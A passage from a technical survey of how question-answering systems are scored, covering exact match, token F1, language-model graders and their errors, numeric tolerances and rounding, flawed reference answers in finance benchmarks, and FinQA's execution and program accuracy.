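Among the ten systems that had all learned to give short answers, F1 ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly. Adding two entries from a model that gives long answers made its ranking unreliable. Exact match was less accurate than F1 on the original ten, and adding the two entries made its ranking unreliable too.

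Writing reference answers as patterns (regular expressions) can help, because one pattern can match several spellings or word orders. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on CuratedTREC, an older test whose references are patterns. The scores were still about 10 points below human judgement on average, but they ranked the systems in the same order, apart from the two InstructGPT entries. However, somebody has to write a pattern for every question.

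### Model graders in recent studies

Ho and colleagues also checked exact match, F1 and their three model graders against human marks. They sampled 200 questions from their four tests, dropped those with a wrong reference answer, and marked the eight models' answers to the remaining 161, 1,288 in total. The Pearson correlation with the human marks was 0.17 for exact match and 0.36 for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5. For the graders it was 0.65 (Mistral 7B), 0.75 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.85 (Qwen 2.5 72B).

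The two low figures are partly due to the models answering in sentences, which exact match scores as wrong whether or not the answer is correct. The correlation between exact match and the human marks was only 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the strongest models in the study. Exact match would probably agree with human marks much more closely for a model that had learned to reply with just a name or date.

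Qwen's grades correlated with human judgement at 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names, but only 0.35 for occupations. The occupation figure comes from just 72 answers. In one example, the question was which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which Qwen marked correct and the human annotator marked wrong. The grading prompt had no rule for answers that list too many items, and the annotators must have had a stricter rule in mind.

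*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Telugu. Five native speakers rated 400 answers from four models on a scale from 1 to 5. Spearman correlations with the average rating were 0.37 for exact match and 0.49 for F1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.86 as a grader, and three sizes of the open model Gemma 3 reached 0.57, 0.81 and 0.80, from smallest to largest. The researchers had refined the grading prompt to bring its scores closer to human ratings. If they refined it on the same 400 answers, the graders' correlations are probably a little too high.

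Lists need a different procedure, because a grader given a whole list tends to accept it when most of the items look plausible. *ListQA* splits the reference list and the model's list into items, then pairs items across the two lists to maximize the number of shared words. A grader judges each pair, and any item left over from the model's list counts as wrong. Suppose the reference lists three Bruno Mars songs and a model names four, two of them correct. Precision is 2 ÷ 4, recall is 2 ÷ 3, and F1 is 0.57.

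To check this method, people graded 3,313 list items from three models. The method's F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.965 with the F1 calculated from human verdicts, while judging whole lists at once correlated poorly. Word overlap paired items correctly 99.7% of the time. It is good enough for this step because pairing only requires finding the most similar item, not deciding whether that item is right.

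### Errors that graders make

Graders have both accepted wrong long answers and rejected correct ones. People judged 86 of InstructGPT's answers wrong when it was prompted with only the question, and Kamalloo and colleagues found claims that no source supported in 47 of them. Used as a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT's grades therefore ranked the question-only version of InstructGPT first among the 12 systems, with 77.1%, almost 6 points more than people gave it. People scored the version with sample answers in the prompt higher.

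Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found the opposite error in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. People marked five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. The language model used as a grader agreed with the human marks on 93.6% of the short Natural Questions answers from FiD, a system that reads retrieved passages. It agreed on only 69.5% of the long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, where it was too strict, accepting 54% of the answers while people accepted about 80%. Substring match, a simple string search, did better on the same Bing Chat answers, agreeing with people on 82.3%.

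Both studies used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the grader. It was too generous with one set of long answers and too harsh with another, so a grader's bias with one system or prompt doesn't reliably predict its bias with others. Current graders are much more capable, but the Telugu study found that Gemini, a newer model, was more lenient than people with poor answers and stricter with good ones. This makes good and bad systems look closer together than they are.

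Some errors occur because the grader doesn't stick to the reference answer. In Wang and colleagues' study, a system answered "Bidhan Chandra Roy" when asked about the first chief minister of West Bengal. The grader accepted this, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grader may have relied on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted "2018" when the question required "March 25, 2018".

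A model used as a grader might also favour its own answers. Ho and colleagues tested four models by counting how often each accepted its own answer when six other graders all rejected it. Among answers that failed exact match, this happened less than 1% of the time for three of the models and 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that self-preference is not a problem in this task, and grading against a reference answer does leave less room for it than an open-ended judgement of quality. But the count misses any case in which another grader makes the same mistake. When they required only two-thirds of the other graders to reject the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's figure rose to 14.8%.

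### Prompts, versions and cost

The wording of the grading prompt can matter as much as the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues tried several prompts with the same grader on the Bing Chat answers. Asking only for yes or no gave the 69.5% agreement above. Asking for reasons lowered agreement to 55.6%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 80.4%. But on FiD's short answers, the step-by-step prompt lowered agreement from 93.6% to 90.2%. Readers would need the prompt to reproduce a score, so reporting only "we used GPT-3.5 as a judge" is not enough.

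Changing the grader can have a similar effect. Akkiraju and colleagues graded 2,001 of Gemini's Telugu answers with both Gemini and the middle-sized Gemma model. Switching from Gemini to Gemma lowered 46% of the scores and raised 21%. For example, Gemini answered "March 23" where the reference answer was "March twenty-three". Graded by Gemini, this answer scored 5, and graded by Gemma, it scored 1.

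On the 400 answers with human ratings, which came from four models, Gemma gave higher scores on average than people did, so it was not strict in general. Gemini gave lower scores than people did. Changing the grader can therefore lower one system's grades and raise another's, so it isn't safe to compare a new system's grades with old ones from a different grader.

The choice of grader mattered much less in English, on a narrower task. *ListQA* reports scores from a 120-billion-parameter grader and three smaller ones, the smallest with 4 billion, for one model's answers to all 9,045 questions. Average differences between graders were at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every pair ranked the answers almost identically. Judging one short item against one reference item is probably easy enough for a small model. All four graders have downloadable weights, so another team can run the same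 version years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model offered only through its own service.

Graders also cost more than string matching. Li and colleagues measured the time and money needed to score 10,000 answers in 2024:

| Method | Minutes | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 0.05 | none |
| PEDANTS (a small classifier) | 1 | none |
| BERTScore | 4.95 | none |
| GPT-4 | 140 | $120 |
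| Prometheus 2 (an open grader) | 1,123 | none |

The free methods still need a computer, and BERTScore and Prometheus 2 ran on a graphics processor. The prices are out of date, but the difference in speed still matters to anyone who scores answers repeatedly while training a model. Running exact match first and sending only the answers that fail to the grader is an easy saving. Ho and colleagues found that this gave almost the same results as grading everything.

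### A cheaper matcher built on quiz rules

PEDANTS, the small classifier in the table, is a compromise between word overlap and a full model grader. Li and colleagues built it on their quiz rules, which accept well-known aliases but require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. They trained the classifier on the SQuAD ratings from Bulian and colleagues and on examples generated by GPT-4.

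PEDANTS predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which quiz rule applies. It then combines those predictions with F1, precision, recall and the words themselves to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. This lets it require more overlap for a date than for a name, so it can separate the two Biden examples, which F1 alone could not.

Li and colleagues compared the methods with human judgements on eight tests. Exact match and F1 agreed well with people on NQ-Open and HotpotQA, where answers are short, but much less well on tests with longer answers. PEDANTS and GPT-4 were more consistent. On six tests with answers from several models, the researchers also checked whether each method ranked every pair of models as people did. PEDANTS did so on four. GPT-4 was the most reliable overall.

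These results may slightly overstate how well PEDANTS agrees with human judgement, because the annotators followed the same quiz rules that Li and colleagues had used to build it. PEDANTS also has a small vocabulary. If "chilly" and "cold" are missing from it, the metric relies on word overlap and will probably reject one for the other. BEM handles synonyms better, but its training answers were all spans copied from a passage. Bulian and colleagues found in a small experiment that BEM generally accepted answers with extra details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though a generative model might have invented them.

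Li and colleagues collected 504 difficult rulings from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and examined 45 on which all the automatic methods disagreed with the experts. One clue asks about a capital city that the anarchist Peter Kropotkin described in a 19th-century encyclopaedia entry. The reference answer was Moscow, but the judges eventually accepted Saint Petersburg because it was the capital of Russia at the time. A grader would have to check the history and overrule the reference answer to reach the same verdict.

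### When a biased score still ranks systems correctly

A short calculation shows when a flawed measure is good enough for a comparison. Let p be the share of a system's answers that are right. Let r be the average score that the measure gives to right answers, and w the average score it gives to wrong ones. The system's overall score is then:

score = p × r + (1 − p) × w = w + p × (r − w)

Here r is the average score a metric gives to right answers, and w is the average it gives to wrong answers. If r and w are the same for two systems, and r is larger than w, the system with more right answers always gets the higher score. The gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by r − w. For example, if r is 0.8 and w is 0.1, a system with 60% right answers scores 0.52 and one with 70% scores 0.59. The metric ranks them correctly but shows a 10-point gap as 7 points.

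Now suppose the better system answers in full sentences, which lowers its r to 0.5. Its score falls to 0.38, and it appears much worse. InstructGPT had this problem in Kamalloo and colleagues' study. Exact match accepted 78% of the right answers from DPR, which copies spans, but only 18% of those from InstructGPT when its prompt contained no sample answers. Changing the prompt on LoCoMo had a similar effect on a single model's F1.

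Wang and colleagues' results show both outcomes in one study. They scored FiD with exact match and the other four systems, which gave longer answers, with substring match. All figures are percentages:

| System | Natural Questions: people | String match | Shortfall | TriviaQA: people | String match | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 9.7 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 14.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 7.4 |
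| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 57.9 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 17.0 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 14.5 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 8.0 |

On TriviaQA, string matching scored every system between 7.4 and 8.1 points lower than human judges did, and ranked the systems in the same order. TriviaQA's lists of answer aliases probably help. On Natural Questions, string matching scored FiD 9.7 points lower than the judges did, and the other systems at least 14.5 points lower. As a result, it put FiD 1.3 points ahead of ChatGPT-3.5, while the judges had put FiD 4.1 points behind.

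The safest comparisons are between versions of one system that answer in the same format. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten language models, with seven ways of retrieving documents, to see what changes when a user reveals a question gradually over a conversation instead of asking it all at once. Average F1 fell by 5.1 points when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 7.1 points when it used only the latest message.

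The conversation might have made the models wordier, and F1 would then have exaggerated the drop. The design reduced this risk by requiring every model to put its answer after the marker "Answer:" and by using the same reference answers in both conditions. Handa and Azad also rescored the answers of three models with a model grader, and the drop remained across retrieval methods and for both kinds of search, so F1 was adequate for this comparison.

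Even with a shared answer format, F1 compares systems poorly if wrong answers also earn high scores. On ROPES, choosing the wrong one of two similar options can get an F1 of 0.66. This makes w large and r − w small, so a real difference between two systems shrinks and can disappear among the chance variation of a few hundred questions. Exact match is better than F1 on a test like that, as long as the systems give only the name of the option.

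## Comparing numbers when units, rounding or the reference are in doubt

Token F1 compares numbers as words and ignores how close their values are. If the reference answer is "20 percent" and a model answers "39 percent", nearly twice the right value, token F1 is 0.50 because the answers share one of their two words. If the reference answer is 1.639 and the model answers 1.64, F1 is 0 because they share no words, even though the model's answer is off by less than a tenth of a percent.

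DROP and TAT-QA use versions of F1 that handle numbers differently. Dua and colleagues set DROP's F1 to 0 when the numbers in the two answers disagree, however many other words match, so "39 percent" scores 0 against a reference answer with a different number. Their official code is less strict, because it only requires the answer to contain one of the reference answer's numbers. "14 May 2002" still scores 0.67 against "14 May 2003", since both contain 14.

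TAT-QA requires a system to predict both a number and its scale. Zhu and colleagues multiply the two and set F1 to 0 unless the product equals the reference value. An answer of 4.3 with the scale "million" matches 4,300,000, but a share price of 0.22 with the scale "million" does not match a reference of 0.22. When the answer is a single number, this F1 can only be 0 or 1, so it adds no information beyond exact match.

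Testing for equality is fine for a count or a figure copied from a table, but it works badly for calculated answers. A growth rate, for example, can have any number of decimals, and somebody has to decide how many matter.

### Units, percentages and signs

A scorer can ignore units. In their 2026 study of FinQA, Cho and colleagues delete commas, currency symbols and words such as "million" before comparing two numbers. "$746 million" then matches 746, which is right if the report gives its figures in millions. But "746 thousand" also matches 746, and "$4.3 million" still fails against 4300000. Converting both answers to the same unit avoids these errors, but only works if the unit of the reference answer is known.

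Percentages cause a similar problem. *BizBench* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues, 2023), a set of eight finance tasks, includes CodeFinQA, a part of FinQA rewritten with solutions in Python. In the paper's example, revenue rises from 27.8 to 28.9 billion dollars. FinQA's program subtracts and divides, which gives 0.0396. The Python version also multiplies by 100, which gives 3.96. A model that returns the fraction when the reference answer is a percentage is wrong by a factor of 100, which is outside any sensible tolerance. A scorer could accept either form, but it would then also accept a growth rate of 0.04% where the right answer is 4%.

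The right sign can depend on how one reads the question. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) describes a FinQA question about the variation in a company's lease obligations, which fell from $148 million to $124 million. The model answered −24 and the reference answer was 24. The paper counts this as the model's mistake because it should have given the size of the change without a sign. But −24 is also reasonable, and arguably more informative. A scorer that ignored signs would accept it, but would also accept answers that report a rise as a fall.

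Clarifying the question is often easier than fixing the scorer. For *DOCMATH-EVAL* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024), a test that reuses questions from FinQA and TAT-QA, annotators added a scale such as "(in billions)" to each question. *FinanceReasoning* specifies units, percentage format, sign and decimal places. The scorer can then be strict without penalising a model for guessing the format wrongly. However, scores on the modified questions aren't comparable with scores on the originals.

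### Tolerance and rounding

Once the units and signs agree, the scorer has to decide how close is close enough. There are two common ways to measure the distance:

- absolute error = |answer − reference|
- relative error = |answer − reference| ÷ |reference|

A relative tolerance suits tests that mix small and large amounts, because the permitted error grows with the reference answer. It works badly near zero, and if the reference answer is 0, only 0 passes. It also works badly for calendar years. If the reference answer is 2009, a 1% tolerance accepts every year from 1989 to 2029, and a 0.2% tolerance still accepts errors of up to four years. An absolute tolerance avoids both problems, but needs a different value for each unit.

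Published rules for matching numbers differ a lot. BizBench accepts any answer within 1% of the reference answer, while *FinanceReasoning* allows only 0.2%. *FinanceReasoning* also describes *FinanceMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 1,200 finance problems, as ignoring units and signs. Cho and colleagues use rounding instead of a percentage. The two numbers must have the same sign and agree after rounding to the number of decimals in either the reference answer or the model's answer.

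Suppose a figure rises from 5,735 one year to 5,829 the next, and the question asks for the growth rate. The right calculation is 94 ÷ 5,735, or 1.639%. A common mistake is to divide by the later figure, and 94 ÷ 5,829 gives 1.613%. In the table, the stored reference answer is taken to be 1.639 and every answer is taken to be in percent.

| Answer | Calculation | Relative error | Within 1%? | Within 0.2%? | Agrees after rounding? |
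|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64% | Right | 0.06% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.6% | Right | 2.4% | No | No | Yes |
| 2% | Right | 22% | No | No | Yes |
| 1.613% | Wrong year | 1.6% | No | No | No |
| 1.6% | Wrong year | 2.4% | No | No | Yes |

Both tolerances reject 1.6%, although it is correct to one decimal place. Any tolerance, relative or absolute, wide enough to accept 1.6% will also accept the wrong answer of 1.613%, because 1.613% is closer to 1.639%.

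The rounding rule accepts 1.6% and rejects 1.613%, so a model that calculates wrongly can still be marked correct if it rounds more. To one decimal place, the right and wrong calculations both give 1.6%, and to the nearest whole number, anything from 1.5% up to 2.5% becomes "2%". Asking for two decimal places solves the problem here, because the right calculation then gives 1.64% and the wrong one 1.61%.

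If the true growth rate is g, dividing by the later year instead of the earlier one gives g ÷ (1 + g). The relative error is also g ÷ (1 + g), which is almost equal to g when growth is small. A 1% relative tolerance therefore misses the mistake when growth is below about 1%, and a 0.2% tolerance misses it below about 0.2%. This is a real weakness because figures that barely change from year to year are common in company reports.

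The choice between 1% and 0.2% also matters for real answers. *FinanceReasoning* prints several that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got wrong. Three of them would have passed at 1%:

| Question | Reference answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Relative error | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a put option | 5.46 | 5.44 | 0.37% | Rounding between steps |
| Value of a two-year bond | 854.466 | 851.299 | 0.37% | Added a risk premium to the first year's interest rate |
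| Mortgage principal paid in a year | 4597 | 4634 | 0.80% | Arithmetic |

The model's prices for the option and the bond have the same relative error, but it used the right method for the option and a wrong one for the bond. Under any relative tolerance, both answers pass or both fail, so an evaluator has to check the calculation to tell them apart.

A strict rule also partly measures how well a model does arithmetic without a calculator. *FinanceReasoning* examined 80 DeepSeek-R1 failures. At each level of difficulty, between 37.5% and 45% were calculation errors, a category that includes rounding. Measuring arithmetic is useful if the model will work without tools. If it will have a calculator, a 1% tolerance may measure its financial reasoning better, though it would mark the bond error as correct.

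### When the reference answer is wrong

Careful rounding doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong. Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 FinQA questions that their GPT-4-based system got wrong. In 7 cases, the question or the reference answer was incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous. In 9, the system had retrieved the wrong facts. They attributed the other 84 to faulty reasoning or computation.

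That 7% is a share of the system's errors. The system scored 75.3% on 1,147 test questions, so it got about 283 wrong, and 7% of those is about 20 questions, or 1.7% of the test. This is probably an underestimate. The review covered only questions on which the system and the reference answer disagreed, so it excluded cases where both were wrong in the same way. The faulty-reasoning category also included disputes over format, such as the lease question with its answer of −24.

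A few bad reference answers matter more as models improve. If a much better system got only 5% of the test wrong, including those same 20 questions, they would make up about a third of its errors. Much of the difference between two such systems could then come from how they respond to faulty questions.

*FinanceReasoning* found more faults by checking every question in four public test sets, whether or not a model had got it right. Its annotators corrected the answers to 95 of the 1,330 questions (7.1%) and clarified the wording of another 113. New questions have similar problems. Zhao and colleagues wrote 1,500 questions for DocMath-Eval and had to revise 232 of them (15%) before release, after a second annotator had checked each one.

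Some reference answers are wrong. One question asks for the yield on a bond with a 6% coupon, bought at 89.4535 and sold after four years. The reference program calculated the annual payment as 6% of the purchase price instead of 6% of the face value, which gave a yield of 3.77%. The corrected answer is 8.71%, so a model that gave the right answer would have been marked wrong before the correction.

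Other questions have more than one reasonable answer. One asked for the "change in total cost of revenue" between two years. The cost fell by 3,015, but the reference answer was the percentage change, −5.81. The revised question asks for the change as a percentage.

Corrected questions can still have problems. Another question was about debt due in 2006, which had no answer because the table starts with payments due in 2007. The revised version is about debt due in 2011, but it also dates the figures December 31, 2011, when the table shows the position at the end of 2006. It calls for a "carrying value" as a percentage without specifying what it is a percentage of. The new reference answer, 9.562%, is the 2011 payment as a share of total obligations.

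A reference answer can also go out of date. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, some of which look up values in live web services. They dropped 57 of 1,623 training questions and 4 of 200 development questions because the tools no longer returned the stored values. They kept all 200 test questions, so a model may still lose marks for correctly reporting the current value.

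### The CodeFinQA re-evaluation

*FinanceReasoning* also measured how scores changed after its corrections. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without R1's training in long reasoning. The "before" scores use the original questions and the looser rules, while the "after" scores use the corrected questions and the 0.2% tolerance. CodeFinQA, CodeTAT-QA and FinCode all come from BizBench.

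| Test set | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | V3 before | V3 after | R1 before | R1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 61.76 | 85.41 | 60.88 | 87.42 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 89.24 | 91.67 | 89.58 | 93.75 |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 80.85 | 87.72 | 82.98 | 95.74 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 58.50 | 59.50 | 71.00 | 83.50 |

(A score of 87.72% is impossible with 47 questions, so that figure is probably a misprint.)

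On CodeFinQA, both models' scores rose by more than 23 points and their ranking reversed. The corrections can't explain the whole increase. They affected 113 questions, or 14.21% of the set, so they could have added at most 14.21 points, and only if a model had failed all of those questions before and passed them all afterwards.

V3's correct answers rose from 491 to 679, a gain of 188, and R1's rose from 484 to 695, a gain of 211. At least 75 of V3's gains and 98 of R1's must therefore have come from questions outside the 113. The tolerance also became five times stricter, which on its own should have lowered the scores.

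The most likely explanation is the format of the answers. CodeFinQA's reference answers give percentages multiplied by 100, but a model asked for a "percent change" can't tell from the question whether 0.0396 is acceptable. Earlier results from Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also support this explanation. On 844 CodeFinQA questions, with a 1% tolerance, GPT-3.5 scored 67.5% and GPT-4 78.8%. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than GPT-3.5, so it would be very surprising if it were really worse at these questions. The BizBench prompts included three worked examples, which could show a model what form the answer should take. If the DeepSeek models saw no examples, they may have lost many marks for returning fractions.

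*FinanceReasoning* mentions specifying units, percentage formats, signs and decimals as part of its stricter evaluation, and one of its revised FinanceMath questions has a new instruction to answer to three decimal places. If the annotators added similar instructions to CodeFinQA questions without counting them among the 113, that could explain most of the rise. The paper doesn't say whether they did, whether the models answered in prose or in Python for this comparison, or whether both runs used the same format.

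Much of the increase therefore remains unexplained. Testing each model on the old and new questions, and scoring both sets of answers under the old and new rules, would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the rules. Half of that work is rescoring stored answers, which would take little effort.

The reversal is weak evidence about the two models. Out of 795 questions, R1 trailed V3 by 7 before and led by 16 afterwards. A score of around 61% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain the first gap of 0.9 points and perhaps the second of 2.0. R1's improvement relative to V3 on all four test sets is more convincing. On FinanceMath, its lead grew from 12.5 points to 24. Faulty questions and mismatched formats had probably made R1's advantage look smaller than it was.

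### Measuring the size of an error

All the rules so far score a numerical answer as a pass or a fail. In *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) instead measured the size of the error. They collected 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations, and scored six open models on them with two measures from forecasting.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the sum of the answer and the reference answer, ignoring signs in that sum, and averages the results:

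sMAPE = 100% × average of [ |answer − reference| ÷ (|answer| + |reference|) ]

The percentage error for each answer is the difference between the model's number and the correct one, divided by their sum. The score runs from 0% for a perfect set of answers to 100%, which is also the score for an answer that the scoring program can't read. If a patient should stop taking a drug 8 hours before an anaesthetic and a model says 24, the error is 16 ÷ 32, or 50%. If the time difference between two cities is 3 hours and a model says 5, the error is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Exact match gives both answers a score of 0.

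Despite its name, sMAPE isn't quite symmetric. With a reference answer of 100, an answer of 50 has an error of 33%, while an answer of 150 has an error of 20%. sMAPE is also unsuitable for calendar years, for the same reason that a relative tolerance is.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares each error with how much the reference answers vary. A nine-year error is small if the answers span centuries but large if they all fall within one sporting career. Abbood and colleagues describe dividing each error by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the reference answers from their mean. They calculate the mean separately for each unit, such as days or years. A MASE of 1 means that the model's errors are, on average, as large as the typical spread of the answers.

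However, the formula they print divides each error by that particular question's distance from the mean:

MASE = average of [ |answer − reference| ÷ |reference − mean of the references| ]

This version gives very different results because it divides each error by the distance between the reference answer and the mean. Suppose the mean is 50 and a model is off by 2. If the reference answer is 80, the scaled error is 2 ÷ 30, or 0.07. If the reference answer is 50.1, it is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20, so a few questions with reference answers close to the mean can dominate the average. Anyone reusing the measure should check which version the code computes.

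The choice of measure changed the ranking. Llama-3.3-70B had the best exact match, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest sMAPE, because Llama made some enormous errors. Asked how many days the helicopter Ingenuity took to reach Mars, Llama answered 0.057, while the reference answer was 418. (The reference answer looks wrong too, at least as the paper words the question. The spacecraft launched on 30 July 2020 and landed on 18 February 2021, which is 203 days.)

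Overall, sMAPE and exact match ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of −0.82 and −0.92 on the two sources of questions. The correlations are negative because a lower sMAPE is better. The MASE ranking was much less similar to the exact match ranking, and Llama-3.1-8B moved from last place to second. Abbood and colleagues suspect that the Qwen and Phi models did worse on MASE because their training included synthetic data, which distorted what they learned about plausible dates and durations.

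With six models, that is only a guess, and the MASE figures are unstable. On questions about Wikipedia tables, answers that were too high had an average MASE of 48.09 with a standard deviation of 334.80, while answers that were too low averaged 0.55. The higher average probably depends on a handful of questions. Abbood and colleagues say that the benefits of both measures still need checking, for example against human preferences.

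On the table questions, 49.5% of all numerical errors were off by exactly 1. Some of these answers may be right. Given only the years, a person born in 1970 who won a prize in 2000 could have been 29 or 30 at the time. For such questions it is better to store both answers as correct than to allow an error of 1 everywhere, because other questions have only one right answer. In the other source, some questions were written to test whether a model counts the first or last day of a period. These made up 7% of the questions but accounted for 22% of the off-by-one errors.

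The size of an error matters most when the harm grows with it. If a patient should stop a drug 8 hours before an operation, telling them 24 hours could be much worse than telling them 9. Size also matters for estimates, such as how long a project will take, where being off by a few percent does little harm. Pass-or-fail scoring is better when the number has to be exactly right, as on an invoice or a tax return. A small mistake there may even be worse than a large one, because people are less likely to notice it.

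An evaluator can report the share of answers that fall within each of several tolerances. Dariani and colleagues found that 57% of the numerical values in their chemistry task matched the tools' output exactly and 92% were within 1%. Together, the two figures show that most mismatches were tiny, which neither shows alone. Unlike an average error, these shares don't change much if one answer is wrong by a factor of a million.

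## Execution accuracy and program accuracy

Before FinQA, tests of numerical reasoning such as DROP scored only the final result. Chen and colleagues used FinQA's reference programs to score the calculation too. They called the score for the result execution accuracy and the score for the calculation program accuracy.

### FinQA's notation

A FinQA program is a short list of steps. Each step consists of an operation followed by its arguments in brackets. There are ten operations:

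| Operation | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| add, subtract, multiply, divide | Two numbers | A number |
| exp | Two numbers | The first number raised to the power of the second |
| greater | Two numbers | Yes if the first is larger, otherwise no |
| table-sum, table-average, table-max, table-min | The name of a table row | The sum, average, maximum or minimum of that row |

An argument of an arithmetic operation can be a number from the report, a constant such as const_1000, or the result of an earlier step. The symbol #0 stands for the result of the first step, #1 for the result of the second, and so on. Programs use constants to convert units, such as turning 1.5 billion into 1,500 million before adding 50 million. They also use constants for numbers that the report only implies, such as the 3 needed to average three years.

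One question, about the navigation company Garmin, asks how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, based on the average fair value of options. The text of the report gives the total value of the vested shares, which was 9,413 in 2006 and 8,249 in 2005. The table gives values per option of 20.01 and 9.48. The program divides each total by the value for its year, then subtracts:

divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1)

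The first two steps give 470.4 and 870.1, and the last gives −399.7.

In FinQA, 59% of programs have one step, 33% have two and 8% have three or more. Division makes up 45% of all operations, because financial questions often require a ratio or a growth rate.

### One question scored both ways

In the credit-line question, the reference program is subtract(746, 554), the total minus the amount still available, and the reference answer is 192.

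To compute execution accuracy, the evaluator runs the model's program and checks whether the result is 192. To compute program accuracy, the evaluator replaces every argument in both programs with a symbol, so that 746 becomes a and 554 becomes b. The reference program is then a − b, and the model's program passes if it is mathematically equivalent to that expression.

Here are four possible answers:

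| Program | What it does | Result | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract(746, 554) | Subtracts the available amount from the total | 192 | Pass | Pass |
| divide(554, 746), subtract(const_1, #0), multiply(#1, 746) | Finds the share drawn and multiplies it by the total | 192 | Pass | Fail |
| add(150, 42) | Adds two unrelated amounts | 192 | Pass | Fail |
| multiply(554, const_1000000) | Writes out the available amount in dollars | 554,000,000 | Fail | Fail |

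The last program is the real output of FinQANet, the system Chen and colleagues built for the test. The second and third are made up, and the third assumes that the report also mentions amounts of 150 and 42.

The second program is roundabout but sound. It fails program accuracy because the constant 1 is also replaced by a symbol, c, and c − b ÷ a is no longer the share drawn when c is unknown. The third program is wrong and reaches 192 by luck. Neither measure scores both programs correctly. If the four rows were a model's answers to four different questions, its execution accuracy would be 75% and its program accuracy 25%, although 50% of its calculations would be sound.

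Chen and colleagues report both measures for this reason, since execution accuracy tends to overestimate a system and program accuracy to underestimate it.

### Equivalent programs and identical strings

FinQA's test of equivalence ignores differences in the order of steps and arguments when they don't affect the result. Chen and colleagues give this pair as an example:

- add(a1, a2), add(a3, a4), subtract(#0, #1)
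- add(a4, a3), add(a1, a2), subtract(#1, #0)

The first program computes (a1 + a2) − (a3 + a4). The second computes a3 + a4 before a1 + a2 and swaps the arguments of the subtraction to match, so the programs are equivalent.

Program accuracy may reject a correct program that contains a constant. For the growth from 5,735 to 5,829 in the previous section, a reference program might be subtract(5829, 5735), divide(#0, 5735), or (a − b) ÷ b in symbols. Another analyst might write divide(5829, 5735), subtract(#0, const_1), which is a ÷ b − 1. These formulas are algebraically identical, and both give 1.639%. But the published rule replaces all the arguments with symbols, including const_1, so the second program becomes a ÷ b − c. This equals the first only when c is 1, so under the published rule, program accuracy should reject the second program.

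Scoring code that kept constants as numbers would accept the pair. Because growth rates are common in company reports, evaluators should test their own code on this example before relying on its scores.

A model can also lose credit under program accuracy by converting units before it writes the program. One FinQA question asks for a revolving credit facility of $945.5 million as a percentage of a $1.4 billion total. The reference program, multiply(1.4, const_1000), divide(945.5, #0), gives 67.5%. A model that wrote divide(945.5, 1400) would get the same answer, but its program would not match the reference because its symbolic form is a ÷ d rather than a ÷ (b × c).

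Computer algebra is a standard way to test whether two expressions are equivalent. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a test of university-level mathematics, compares a model's answer with the reference answer by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the difference with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. If the result is 0, the expressions are equivalent. If SymPy can't parse one of them or takes longer than five seconds, the scorer counts them as different. A check like this can reject a correct expression, but it should rarely accept a wrong one.

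Some evaluators use "program accuracy" to mean a much stricter test. Cho and colleagues require the first non-empty line of the model's output to match the reference program character for character. The documentation of the FinLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of financial language models, also describes FinQA's program accuracy as an exact match with the reference program.

The two versions can score the same program differently. In one question, a company's operating profit was $2,014 million in 2012 and $2,098 million in 2013, and the model must calculate the 2014 profit at the same growth rate. The reference program is divide(2098, 2014), multiply(2098, #0). If a model writes multiply(#0, 2098) as the second step, it passes FinQA's test but fails the string match. The same happens if it multiplies 2,098 by itself and then divides by 2,014. String matching can therefore only lower program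 accuracy, so a strict score from 2026 isn't comparable with a symbolic score from 2021.

### The right number from the wrong place

FinQA's arithmetic operations take numbers, and the program doesn't record where in the report each number came from. The operating-profit question mentions the year 2014, and the 2012 profit is also 2,014. A model that mistakenly used the year instead of the profit would still produce the reference program, divide(2098, 2014), multiply(2098, #0), and would pass execution accuracy, symbolic program accuracy and the strict string match.

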